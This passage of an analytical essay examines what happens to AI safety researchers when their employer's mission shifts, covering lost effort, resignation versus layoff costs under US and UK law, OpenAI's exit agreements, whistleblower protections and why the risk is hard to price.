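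The participants were students doing a dull task for fifteen minutes, with no career at stake. Working for the opposing candidate is also more extreme than most mission drift, since a safety researcher moved to product work is rarely helping a cause they want to defeat. Carpenter and Gong mention much smaller effects in earlier online experiments where workers could earn money for a charity.

Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, studied employees of a humanitarian non-profit, who are more realistic participants than Carpenter and Gong's students. They too chose to put in more effort when a project matched their mission. But Gerhards found some evidence that high bonuses displaced their own motivation, an effect Carpenter and Gong did not find. So it is unclear whether an employer could safely use bonuses for staff who still believe in the work.

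### Doctors and broken promises

Doctors are a closer comparison for safety researchers than students are, because doctors have professional standards that their employer did not write. In *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, Bunderson (2001) studied medical professionals who thought their organisation had broken its side of the psychological contract, and separated its administrative obligations from its professional ones. A hospital might break an administrative obligation by running its offices badly, and a professional one by making it harder to give patients good care.

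Broken administrative promises were most strongly linked to dissatisfaction, thoughts of quitting and departures. Broken professional promises were most strongly linked to weaker commitment to the employer, lower productivity and less satisfied patients. If safety staff are similar, cutting their benefits will lead to resignations, while abandoning their cause is more likely to lead to worse work.

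Bunderson's study shows that these things occurred together, but not which caused which. A doctor whose patients were already unhappy might be quicker to conclude that the hospital had let the profession down.

In the Chinese hospital study by Deng and colleagues, some staff responded to an abandoned cause by doing more for patients. This seems to contradict Bunderson, but the effect was tiny. Multiplying the estimates for each step between noticing the breach and acting on it gives a rise of about 0.004 points in extra service for each one-point rise in perceived breach, with both measured on five-point scales. The overall correlation between perceived breach and extra service was 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

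Only 362 of the 771 staff who received the first questionnaire were in the final sample, and people who had lost interest in the hospital may have been among the first to drop out. The study is still useful evidence that some people respond constructively, but an employer would be unwise to count on that response.

Good treatment may not restore the effort either. In *Combined Effects of Organizational and Professional Identification on the Reciprocity Dynamic*, Hekman, Bigley and colleagues examined whether doctors who felt supported by their employer performed better. The link was strongest among doctors who identified closely with their employer and only weakly with their profession, and weakest among those who did the opposite. A safety researcher who is more loyal to the field than to the company might enjoy better perks without working harder for the company's new goals.

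### US federal scientists since 2025

The federal studies cover years when career staff were fairly safe from political pressure. That changed in 2025, when the Trump administration set out to shrink the workforce and redirect much of its science. More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the government that year, about 14% of those employed at the end of 2024, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* quoted in Slashdot's *US Government Lost More Than 10,000 STEM PhDs Last Year*. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reported that about 1,100 left the National Institutes of Health, compared with 421 the year before.

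These losses are far larger than any in the earlier studies, and few of them were formal layoffs. Some scientists surely left because they objected to the new purpose, but the government was also paying people to leave. Under its deferred resignation programme, staff who resigned in early 2025 could keep their full salary until the end of September, or until December if they could retire. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that about a third of the 15,000 people who left the science agencies took this offer.

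Others left because they feared being fired, though official figures count them as voluntary departures, according to *Science*, quoted in colleges4us' *Ph.D.s in STEM, Health Roles Fled Federal Agencies* (2026). Age made leaving easier for some. At NASA, the average employee was 48 in 2023 and 23% could already retire, according to *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026).

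Federal jobs were also lost outside science. E&E News' *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies* reports that the science agencies' workforce fell by almost 12% between September 2024 and December 2025. Zhang gives a fall of about 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce over a slightly shorter period. Much of the science agencies' loss was therefore probably due to pressure on federal employees in general.

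The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American AI testing center, shrank by 17%. More than 700 people left, but only about 80 through the deferred resignation programme, and the records show no completed layoffs. That makes the institute a better place than NASA to look for people who left because of the work itself, though the figures include dismissed new recruits and do not separate AI staff from other employees.

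Some scientists kept their jobs but had less to do. GovExec (2026) reported that Congress had largely rejected the president's proposed cuts to science budgets, but that the administration still reduced spending by cancelling grants. An official who managed those grants could keep the same title, salary and formal budget but have far fewer projects. The departure figures don't measure how that official's work has changed.

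### Why counting resignations misses much of the effect

No study has measured leaving and reduced effort in the same unit, so nobody knows exactly how people's responses divide between the two. But the federal evidence clearly suggests that when the president changed in ordinary times, a few senior people left, and most others stayed and did slightly worse work.

Small losses of effort can matter more than departures. Suppose a change of purpose makes two extra people leave a group of 100, and the other 98 each do 5% less. If everyone's work was equally valuable, the group loses 2% of its output through the departures and 4.9% through lower effort, so counting only resignations would miss about 70% of the loss. Lower effort would outweigh the two departures if the remaining staff each did just over 2% less. The departures would matter more if the two who left were the only ones who knew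 how to run an important test.

Departures also show up late in staffing data. In the data to December 2025, NASA had lost 12% of its staff since Trump took office. With January included, the loss was 24%. The deferred resignation programme accounted for 95% of the additional departures, and many of those people had decided to leave months earlier.

Lower effort is also likely to hurt the work that depends most on judgment, as it did with the larger contracts. A tester who has lost faith in the employer can still run every test on the list, but may stop following up odd results or accept an engineer's first explanation. The record will show a complete set of tests whether or not this happens.

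Whether this harms the public depends on the new purpose. If a company moves its safety researchers to making a chatbot more addictive, the public may benefit if they do it badly. If a government moves researchers from a minor risk to a serious one, their reluctance could be dangerous. By contrast, the procurement officers' poor morale cost taxpayers money whichever president they disliked.

### How far this applies to AI safety staff

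AI researchers can probably leave more easily than federal officials, because other companies want to hire them. Bolton and colleagues found that when local unemployment was five percentage points lower, the share of senior executives who left in a year was about 1.5 percentage points higher, almost as large an effect as that of a new president. Spenkuch and colleagues point out that private companies can reassign unhappy staff more easily, so it is unclear whether a mismatch does more damage in business or in government. An AI company might therefore lose more people than a federal agency but keep fewer unmotivated ones.

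Shares have the opposite effect. Waiting for shares to vest gives an employee a reason to stay but not necessarily to work hard, because one person's effort barely affects the value of a large company. Shares are therefore more like the students' $20 than their bonus. They could keep a disappointed researcher in the job for years, working only as hard as someone who no longer believes in it. A company can tie new grants to performance, but this works best when a manager can count the output, and a manager can't count the faults that a tester didn't look for.

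Civil servants also know when they join that the president will change. Spenkuch and colleagues suggest that people who would mind this too much may never apply, which would make the effects smaller in the federal government than elsewhere. Someone who joined OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it had less warning that this might change. The studies probably apply better to the government AI institutes than to the companies, although staff hired to work on one danger may care more about their subject than a procurement officer does about party politics.

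These effects would be hard to check in a small team. Suppose each member of a seven-person team has a 20% chance of leaving in a normal year. Three or more will leave in about 15% of years by chance alone, so even the loss of nearly half the team would be weak evidence that its purpose had changed. Measuring effort would be even harder. Spenkuch and colleagues needed about a million contracts to detect a 6% rise in overruns, while a safety team might test a dozen models a year, each different from the last.

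## What does resigning cost that a layoff does not?

The law usually treats an employee who resigns because the job's purpose has changed like anyone else who quits. A laid-off colleague may get notice, severance pay and unemployment benefit, which are meant for people whose employer lets them go. The size of the difference depends on the country and on how many people the employer lays off at once.

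### Notice, pay and benefits

No US federal law requires severance pay, and an employer that dismisses one person usually doesn't have to give notice. The WARN Act, the federal law on mass layoffs, requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice, but generally only if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. California has a similar law with the same 50-person minimum. A company that closed a seven-person safety team might therefore owe the team nothing under either law. Many technology companies offer severance anyway, usually in return for a promise not to sue.

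British employees have more protection. After two years, those made redundant are entitled to a week's notice for each year of service, up to 12 weeks, and to redundancy pay based on age, service and a weekly wage capped at £751. If an employer fails to consult staff before a large round of redundancies, a tribunal can award each of them up to 180 days' pay. That maximum doubled in April 2026, according to Pienaar, a non-practising solicitor. Someone who resigns gets paid for the notice they work but has no right to redundancy pay.

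Unemployment benefit depends on why the person left. California pays nothing to people who quit without "good cause", which roughly means a reason that would lead a reasonable person to quit even if they wanted to keep the job. In Britain, someone who leaves voluntarily without a good reason can lose Jobseeker's Allowance for up to 13 weeks.

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which the purpose of the work changed but the employment continued. An Indiana company closed its foundry and moved Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, to a department that made turrets for tanks. Thomas asked for a layoff and quit when the company refused. Indiana denied him unemployment benefits, but the court ruled that this violated his religious freedom. A researcher with secular objections to a military contract can't rely on that ruling and would have to persuade the state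 that the objection was good cause for quitting.

### Shares and visas

Employees who resign and employees who are laid off both normally lose their unvested shares, though a company may let some extra shares vest as part of a severance package. But only those who resign choose to give up shares they could have earned by staying.

US immigration rules are also similar for both, at least for now. Workers on several visas, including the H-1B for skilled workers and the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, can stay for up to 60 days after their employment ends, or until their permitted stay expires if that is sooner. This applies whether they resigned or lost their jobs, according to official guidance reproduced by Temple University. But an employer that dismisses an H-1B worker early must offer to pay for the journey home, and it doesn't have to if the worker resigns.

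The Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period in September 2026. Affected workers would have to leave the US as soon as their jobs ended, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, objected. Its submission, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), pointed out that a company can currently hire an H-1B worker during the 60 days and often have them start as soon as it files a petition. Without that time, the worker might have to leave and wait abroad. Public comments closed on 10 November, and the rule is still a proposal.

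If it takes effect, it will hurt laid-off workers more than those who resign. An employee who dislikes a change of purpose can find a new sponsor before leaving, but one who loses a job unexpectedly can't. In Britain, the Home Office normally gives sponsored skilled workers 60 days after their employment ends, whether the worker or the employer ended it.

### Why a changed mission rarely breaks the contract

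Most US employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time for almost any lawful reason. An employer that can dismiss a researcher can usually offer them different work instead. California recognises constructive discharge, in which an employer makes conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have to resign. But this only lets the employee treat the resignation as a dismissal. To win anything, they must also show that dismissing them would have been unlawful.

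A promise about the mission could matter legally if it was a lie. Section 970 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to persuade people to move to or within the state for work by knowingly misrepresenting the kind or character of that work. A company might break this law if it recruited a researcher from London to test models when it had already decided to assign the researcher to advertising, but it would not if it sincerely planned the testing job and changed its mind a year later.

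British law gives employees a better chance, but it too protects them more against changes to their duties than against changes to their employer's aims. An employee must show that the employer committed a fundamental breach of contract and that they resigned because of it. In *Land Securities Trillium Ltd v Thornley* (2005), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that neither unreasonable treatment nor a mere "change of emphasis" in the work is enough.

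Jane Thornley, an architect who specialised in broadcast studios, met the test. At the BBC she had led most of her projects from start to finish. After the BBC transferred her department to a property company, outside architects did most of the detailed work, and she did not do the full range of tasks on any project. Her contract let the employer require other reasonable duties, but the original tribunal found that this clause did not let the employer change the nature of her job. She would soon have lost her skills in a fast-moving field. The appeal tribunal upheld the finding of unfair constructive dismissal.

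Even a much broader clause has limits. In *Ciara McCormack v Medivet Group Limited* (2024), the contract allowed the board of a veterinary company to change a senior manager's responsibilities "as it shall think fit". The judge ruled that the company still had to use this power honestly, rationally and for its proper purpose. A new chief executive had taken pricing and property away from the manager before settling her new role, without properly consulting her or giving a good reason. The judge accepted that the restructuring was genuine but still found a fundamental breach.

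A safety tester could have a similar case if their contract said they designed and ran tests, but the employer gave all of that work to an outside firm and left the tester to manage the firm. The head of a testing team could also have a case if they lost both their staff and the authority to choose the tests. The case would be much weaker if the tester did the same work but executives began to ignore the results, or if the company sold its models to an army. A ban on publishing would probably count only if the contract gave the employee a right to publish.

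Deciding when to resign is hard for anyone whose job changes gradually. Thornley resigned within two weeks of losing her grievance, and the original tribunal noted that if she had waited longer, she might have seemed to accept the new terms. An employee who spends a year collecting weak signs of mission drift may have better evidence, but the delay may weaken their legal claim.

An employee who proves a breach can still lose an unfair dismissal claim, because the tribunal decides separately whether the dismissal was fair. In *Genower v Ealing, Hammersmith and Hounslow AHA*, a 1980 case, an employer fundamentally breached the contract by changing a job description, but the tribunals held that the resulting dismissal was fair. Citizens Advice's *Claiming constructive dismissal* warns that "not many claims win". Acas, the British workplace advice service, also calls these claims difficult and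 notes that an employee who signs a settlement agreement can't bring one.

Two of the barriers will fall on 1 January 2027. Employees normally need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but they will need only six months if their job ends on or after that date, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal compensation cap is removed* reports that the limit on compensation for lost earnings, currently £123,543 or a year's pay, whichever is lower, will also go. Both changes could help AI researchers, who often change jobs quickly and earn a great deal, but neither makes a changed mission a breach of contract.

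Parliament has made a similar distinction for "fire and rehire", in which an employer dismisses staff who refuse new terms and offers them their jobs back on those terms. From the same date, dismissing staff this way to cut pay, leave or pensions will automatically be unfair unless the employer is in serious financial trouble. The UK government's *Factsheet* (2026) says a change of job role will not have this protection. A tribunal will instead consider whether the dismissal was fair, including whether the employer consulted staff and offered anything in return.

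### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leaving OpenAI could once have cost people shares they had already earned. On 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced their departures, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the company's exit agreement. According to the extract in Willison (2024), the agreement banned departing staff for life from criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

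Companies usually buy a departing employee's silence with severance. OpenAI instead threatened to take away compensation that employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement to stay silent. The threat was strongest against long-serving staff with the most shares, who were also likely to know the most about the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

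Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. Altman may not have read them closely. The threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

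On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. The following month CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former staff alike when it arranged share sales. This mattered because shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't sell them.

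Less is known about what AI companies ask departing staff to sign now. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it was removing the terms. Ordinary confidentiality agreements, like the one that covered Sharma's internal documents at Anthropic, are still common. They are easier to defend because a company has real secrets, but they can also hide evidence that a team's purpose has changed.

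### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers some reports of danger even if nobody has broken the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Their employer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

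Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. At OpenAI, this could help a tester's warning reach directors even if a research manager dismissed it.

The danger, though, must involve a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that such risks are hard to calculate, which may deter people from reporting them. The law also leaves out contractors and does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, but an employee can also sue for damages.

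Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, which could cover some changes to a job's purpose. If a company says in its safety framework that it tests every new model for biological risks, and managers quietly stop the tests, an employee can report that. But the company can change the framework openly and publish its reasons. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its commitments to pause, so an employee who objected would have had no hidden breach to disclose.

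No equivalent federal law covers AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill from six senators, would protect people who report security weaknesses or violations involving AI. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage disclosures. The bill went to a committee in May 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no action since. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

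British law sets a much lower threshold for danger. It protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or certain other wrongs. They need no minimum length of service. They can normally go to their employer or an official body on a government list, but must meet stricter conditions to be protected if they go to a newspaper. The law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

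AISI's staff can also complain under the Civil Service Code, which requires officials to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. An official who thinks an instruction breaks the code can raise it with a manager or a nominated officer, then with the independent Civil Service Commission. A tester told to alter a finding would have a strong complaint, but one told to stop studying discrimination would not, because ministers may set priorities. If officials have used these procedures and still can't carry out their instructions, the code says they will have to resign.

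US law protects federal staff, including those at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, when they disclose lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. It does not cover disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the decision involves one of those wrongs.

Most disagreements about purpose fall outside these rules. Suppose a company moves four of its six safety researchers to work on making its chatbot more popular. The other two still run every test in the safety framework, though less thoroughly than before. The researchers may be right that the public is worse off, but unless they can point to a particular danger or a broken rule, they have only an opinion about how the company should use its staff.

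### One researcher, two ways out

A hypothetical researcher in California has worked for an AI company for three years on an H-1B visa. The researcher earns $260,000 a year and was promised 4,000 shares in equal monthly parts over four years. In one version, the company lays off the researcher and 59 colleagues at the same site. In the other, it moves the researcher from safety tests to product work at the same pay, and the researcher resigns. The severance and extra shares in the table are assumptions, since no law requires them.

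| | Laid off | Resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days' pay, about $43,000 | Pay until the last day of work |
| Severance | 12 weeks' pay, $60,000, in return for a promise not to sue | None |
| Unemployment benefit | Up to $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700 | None, unless the state accepts the reason as good cause |
| Shares | Keeps 3,000 and receives 250 extra, but loses 750 | Keeps 3,000 and loses 1,000 |
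| Health insurance | Can usually stay on the company's plan for 18 months at their own expense | The same |
| Visa | Up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, plus the notice period | Up to 60 days, but can choose when they begin |
| Legal claims | Gives most of them up in return for severance | Keeps them, but probably has none over the change of purpose |

If the company had laid off only this researcher, it would not have owed the 60 days' notice. If it had also offered no severance, the main financial advantage of a layoff over resigning would have been the unemployment benefit.

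In London, a 30-year-old on £156,000 who was laid off after the same length of service would be entitled to three weeks' notice, worth £9,000, and £2,253 in redundancy pay. Many contracts provide more. They could also claim Jobseeker's Allowance of about £95 a week for up to six months. If they resigned instead, they would receive only their pay while working their notice, and might wait 13 weeks for the allowance. After a layoff, they could also claim unfair dismissal if the employer had chosen unfairly whom to dismiss. After resigning, they would first have to prove that their resignation counted as a dismissal.

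## Why is this risk harder to price than a layoff?

An employee can roughly price the risk of a layoff by multiplying the yearly chance of losing the job by the cost of losing it. Economists have measured both numbers for large groups of workers, but nobody has measured either for a change of purpose. More data would only partly help, because people often disagree about whether the purpose changed, when it changed and how much anyone lost.

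### What makes a layoff priceable

A layoff happens on a known date and shows up in payroll records. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) uses US Social Security records to study men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. It counts a man as laid off if his earnings from an employer stopped after at least three years while that employer, which had at least 50 staff, shrank by 30% or more. Anyone with the records could apply that rule and get the same answer without asking the man what he thought of the job.

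The yearly chance of such a layoff rose from 1.9% in 1980 to 5.0% in 1983, during a deep recession. Davis and von Wachter also compared the laid-off men's later earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs. Over 20 years, the average loss was worth 1.71 years of previous pay, after discounting future earnings at 5% a year. The loss was 1.06 years for men laid off when national unemployment was below 5%, and 2.82 years when it was 8% or higher.

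An AI researcher would probably lose less than this, because several laboratories may want to hire them. Mass layoffs are also worse than most job losses, many of which cause little hardship. But the researcher can start from the published figures and adjust them for age, pay and the state of the job market.

Where workers can see layoffs coming, employers may have to pay them extra in advance. Abowd and Ashenfelter (1981), in *Anticipated Unemployment, Temporary Layoffs, and Compensating Wage Differentials*, estimated this premium for American men in stable jobs in the early 1970s. It was typically 2% to 6% of pay, and reached 14% for car workers in 1974. In their model, leaving aside unemployment benefit,

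extra pay ≈ (expected share of hours lost)² ÷ 2e + r × (variability of hours)² ÷ 2,

where e measures how readily people change their hours when pay changes, and r measures how much they dislike risk. In the main estimate the average premium was 3.8%. Only 0.6 percentage points of that paid for the hours that workers expected to lose, while the other 3.2 paid for not knowing how many it would be. To estimate both parts, Abowd and Ashenfelter needed to know how often layoffs happened in a given job, how long they lasted and how much they varied, all of which a worker can in principle find out.

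Even jobs with a higher risk of layoff don't always pay more. *Unemployment risk and wage differentials* (2015) starts from the observation that less secure jobs often pay less than secure ones, even when the workers look identical. An earlier version, *Unemployment Risk and Wage Differentials* (2013), explains that people value security more when their job is much better than their alternatives, so the better-paid jobs can also be the more secure ones. A worker may therefore know the risk of a layoff quite precisely and still get no extra pay for it.

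### What people give up for a purpose

Workers also seem to accept lower pay for purpose, at least when they choose a job. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026) compares Swedish private-sector workers between 2001 and 2017. Men in the industries that survey respondents rated most environmentally sustainable earned about 8% less than men with the same occupation and similar skills elsewhere. The gap was about 5% for people who moved between the two kinds of industry and nearly 10% for those who never did.

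Krueger and colleagues interpret this gap as pay that workers give up for a cause. They found that two other explanations didn't fit. Workers in the sustainable industries did not have shorter weeks, and although their pay rose somewhat faster, they still earned roughly 4% less after ten years with the same employer. Some other attraction of these industries could still explain part of the gap. The gap was also only about 3% near the top of the pay scale, where most AI researchers would be.

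Experiments can better isolate the cause because the researcher decides who hears about the employer's social responsibility. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) advertised real short-term jobs on two websites. On Elance, where jobs typically paid hundreds of dollars, freelancers who learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks rarely paid more than a dollar, the average effect was marginal and came mainly from the best performers.

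Survey answers suggested that the Mechanical Turk workers took the message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. If so, the lower pay they accepted would be a poor measure of what purpose is worth. Someone who accepted less money to work for a decent manager loses nothing if the mission changes and the manager stays.

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Brazil's largest job site asked job-seekers to rate made-up postings and promised to use their ratings to match them with real jobs. Some postings included a sign that the company had good environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Job-seekers valued this as much as a pay rise of about 10% of average wages. The effect was strongest for environmental practices and for companies with an outside certification such as B Corp. Signs of good social or governance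 practices had no clear effect on average. This is a little discouraging for AI companies, since a safety mission has more in common with those practices than with environmental ones.

These studies measure how much pay people give up to join. The Swedish data offer the closest thing to a price for losing a purpose. In years when bad news damaged a company's ESG reputation, its staff earned about 1.5% more than in other years, or 1.9% more when Krueger and colleagues followed the same workers over time. The company may have been compensating them for working somewhere less admirable, or it may have been paying bonuses for the extra work that a scandal creates. Krueger and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence only.

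### An invented example

Suppose a safety researcher gives up $40,000 a year because of the purpose of the work, earning $260,000 instead of the $300,000 another employer would pay. That sacrifice of about 13% is larger than most people in the Swedish study seem to have made, but it is believable for someone who joined for the cause.

The researcher faces a 10% chance of a layoff each year. A layoff would leave them $50,000 worse off after severance, benefits and a short job search, so the expected loss is $5,000 a year. There is also a 10% chance each year that the job's purpose will change. The researcher would take 18 months to notice, then resign and forfeit $50,000 in unvested shares. During those 18 months, they would also have given up $60,000 in pay for a purpose that no longer existed. The total loss would be $110,000, so the expected loss is $11,000 a year.

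All the figures in the table are invented.

| What happens | Loss if it happens | Yearly cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Change of purpose, noticed after 6 months | $20,000 in pay and $50,000 in shares | $7,000 |
| Change of purpose, noticed after 18 months | $60,000 in pay and $50,000 in shares | $11,000 |
| Change of purpose, noticed after 3 years | $120,000 in pay and $50,000 in shares | $17,000 |
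| Noticed after 18 months, with a $100,000 gain on vested shares | $110,000 less $100,000 | $1,000 |

The $40,000 is a minimum. A researcher who accepted $40,000 less might have accepted $60,000 less if the employer had asked, and would then lose more than the table shows. The table also leaves out any harm to the public, who were supposed to benefit from the work. A pay rise like the one in the Swedish data would not help much, since 1.9% of $260,000 is about $4,900 a year.

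A layoff can be the more expensive risk. If a layoff cost this researcher the average that Davis and von Wachter found, they would lose about $445,000, and the risk would cost more than $44,000 a year, four times as much as the risk of a change of purpose. But the researcher could look up that average and argue about whether it applied to them, whereas every number in the table for the change of purpose is a guess.

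### Nobody agrees on the date

Each extra month before the researcher notices the change adds $3,333 to the loss, so the price depends heavily on when the change began. Employees can work on noticing sooner, but even in hindsight, two people with full information about the same events may disagree on the starting date.

People could disagree about when, or whether, the purpose of OpenAI's economic research team changed. Some could date the change from the first paper that became difficult to publish, the appointment of a manager who reported to the head of global affairs, or the memo about building solutions. Others could say the team only became more useful to the company and its purpose never changed. If two of these dates were a year apart, a researcher with the same pay and motives as the one in the example would have lost $40,000 more under the earlier date.

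A layoff can also follow months of rumours, and some people will guess earlier than others. But the salary still stops on a definite date, and that date is enough to calculate the loss.

### Nobody outside can verify it

The researcher might ask for a contract that pays $110,000 if the purpose of the job changes. Even if the employer agreed in good faith, the clause would be nearly useless, because a court would have no reliable way to decide whether the purpose had changed.

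Several real cases show how people could dispute whether a clause should pay out. OpenAI and the Financial Times agreed on most of the facts but not on whether the Preparedness team still existed, so a clause that paid out when the employer disbanded a team would have led to a dispute about what counts as a team. At the AI Security Institute, a clause triggered by a change of name would have paid researchers who studied loss of control, even though their work grew after the renaming. One based on headcount would have paid nobody, not even people who had joined to study discrimination.

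Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation that matters. The parties may not have thought of a situation, or they may both know what happened but be unable to prove it to a judge. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, emphasised that when a contract doesn't settle a question, whoever controls the assets decides. At an AI company, the employer controls the models and the computers, so it can redirect the work, and the researcher can only object or leave.

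A more detailed contract would not necessarily be better. An employer that promised in 2023 to keep someone on a fixed list of tests might have had to keep paying for tests that new models had made pointless, and the researcher might not have wanted to keep running them. Both sides have good reasons to leave the job's purpose vague, but that makes a promise about it hard to enforce later.

Courts sometimes hear disputes about an organisation's purpose. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's shift from its original purpose (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But a jury in such a case decides one wealthy plaintiff's claims against a company. Its verdict doesn't establish whether the purpose of a tester's job changed, and few testers could afford to sue over that themselves.

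This may be partly why Brazilian job-seekers responded so strongly to certificates. A certificate is a crude measure of a company's values, but an outside body can withdraw it publicly on a specific date, whereas nobody certifies the purpose of an individual safety role.

### There are too few cases

Davis and von Wachter had a 1% sample of American men covering more than 30 years. Most of the public evidence about safety roles comes from five employers over about three years.

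A researcher could estimate the risk by counting past cases, but a small sample would give a range too wide to be much use in a salary negotiation. Suppose they examined five employers for three years each and found three changes of purpose, or 20% a year. With only 15 observations, the true yearly chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, at 95% confidence. For a loss of $110,000, the expected yearly cost could then be less than $5,000 or more than $50,000.

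Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the 15 observations are independent. The companies compete for the same customers and watch each other closely, so when one drops a commitment, the others may find it easier to do the same. A change of government can redirect an institute that had been stable for years. The history of a company controlled by a nonprofit may also be a poor guide to an ordinary shareholder-owned business, and neither resembles a government department.

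Layoff rates change too, and the rate in the American data more than doubled in three years. But forecasters know roughly why, since layoffs rise in recessions, and Davis and von Wachter found that workers' worries about losing their jobs followed the labour market fairly closely. No published indicator helps forecasters predict changes of purpose in the same way.

### The loss depends on what the employee values

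A laid-off employee can prove their old salary with a payslip, but the value of a job's purpose is subjective and varies greatly from person to person.

In the Brazilian study, Colonnelli and colleagues estimated that skilled workers valued a company's ESG activities about as much as a 16% pay rise, and unskilled workers about as much as a 1.4% rise. A follow-up, *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2025), found that ESG divided job-seekers more than any other benefit did. It appealed most to those who were highly educated, white and politically liberal. Most other benefits appealed to different groups about equally.

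The differences could be wider on a safety team, because some members may welcome the change. Suppose a company moves three testers from publishing research to testing models for the armed forces. One had given up $40,000 a year in salary to be able to publish, and so loses something worth $40,000 a year. Another took the job for the technical problems and loses nothing. The third thinks defence work matters more than papers and would have paid $40,000 a year for the move. Their average loss is zero, but that figure is accurate only for the second tester.

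Pay doesn't reveal how much each worker values the purpose of a job. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* illustrates this with an office where men prefer coffee and women prefer tea. If both drinks cost the employer the same, even a strong difference in taste won't create a gap in pay. Similarly, three testers on identical salaries may value the purpose of their work differently, and the employer has no reason to find out as long as all three accept the job.

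The testers also have reasons to misreport how much they care about the mission. If the company offered compensation for lost purpose, the person who cared only about the technical problems could claim to feel the loss. If it offered lower pay to people who loved the mission, the person who did would be wise to hide it.

### Success can hide the loss

An employer that lays off a third of its staff is often in trouble, so an employee may lose their job at about the same time as their shares lose value. A turn to commercial goals can instead raise the value of the shares by bringing in more customers, which makes the employee richer even though the job no longer has the purpose they joined for.

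In the example, a $100,000 gain on vested shares cuts the loss from $110,000 to $10,000, and the yearly cost of the risk from $11,000 to $1,000. A gain of $160,000 would make the yearly cost minus $5,000, which would imply that the researcher should hope for the change. The arithmetic is correct, but the gain on the shares does nothing to restore the job's purpose.

Whether the money makes up for the change in the job depends on what the researcher wanted. Someone who cared mainly about reducing the danger from AI could give the $100,000 to an independent laboratory, which might achieve more with it than the researcher would have in the old job. Someone who wanted to do the work personally, with particular colleagues and access to the newest models, couldn't use the money to get that back.

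It is also hard to know how much of the gain to count, because nobody can observe what the shares would have been worth if the company had kept its original purpose. Only the part of the gain that the change of purpose caused should reduce the loss. If growing demand for AI would have raised the shares' value by $70,000 anyway, the change accounts for just $30,000. The loss is then $80,000 and the yearly cost is $8,000.

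The same rise in share price makes it harder to leave. If the price doubles, the researcher's $50,000 in unvested shares becomes $100,000, all of which they would give up by resigning. Staff at government institutes don't have this problem because they have no shares. Their loss is easier to see, but they also have no gain to offset it.

### Could anyone insure against it?

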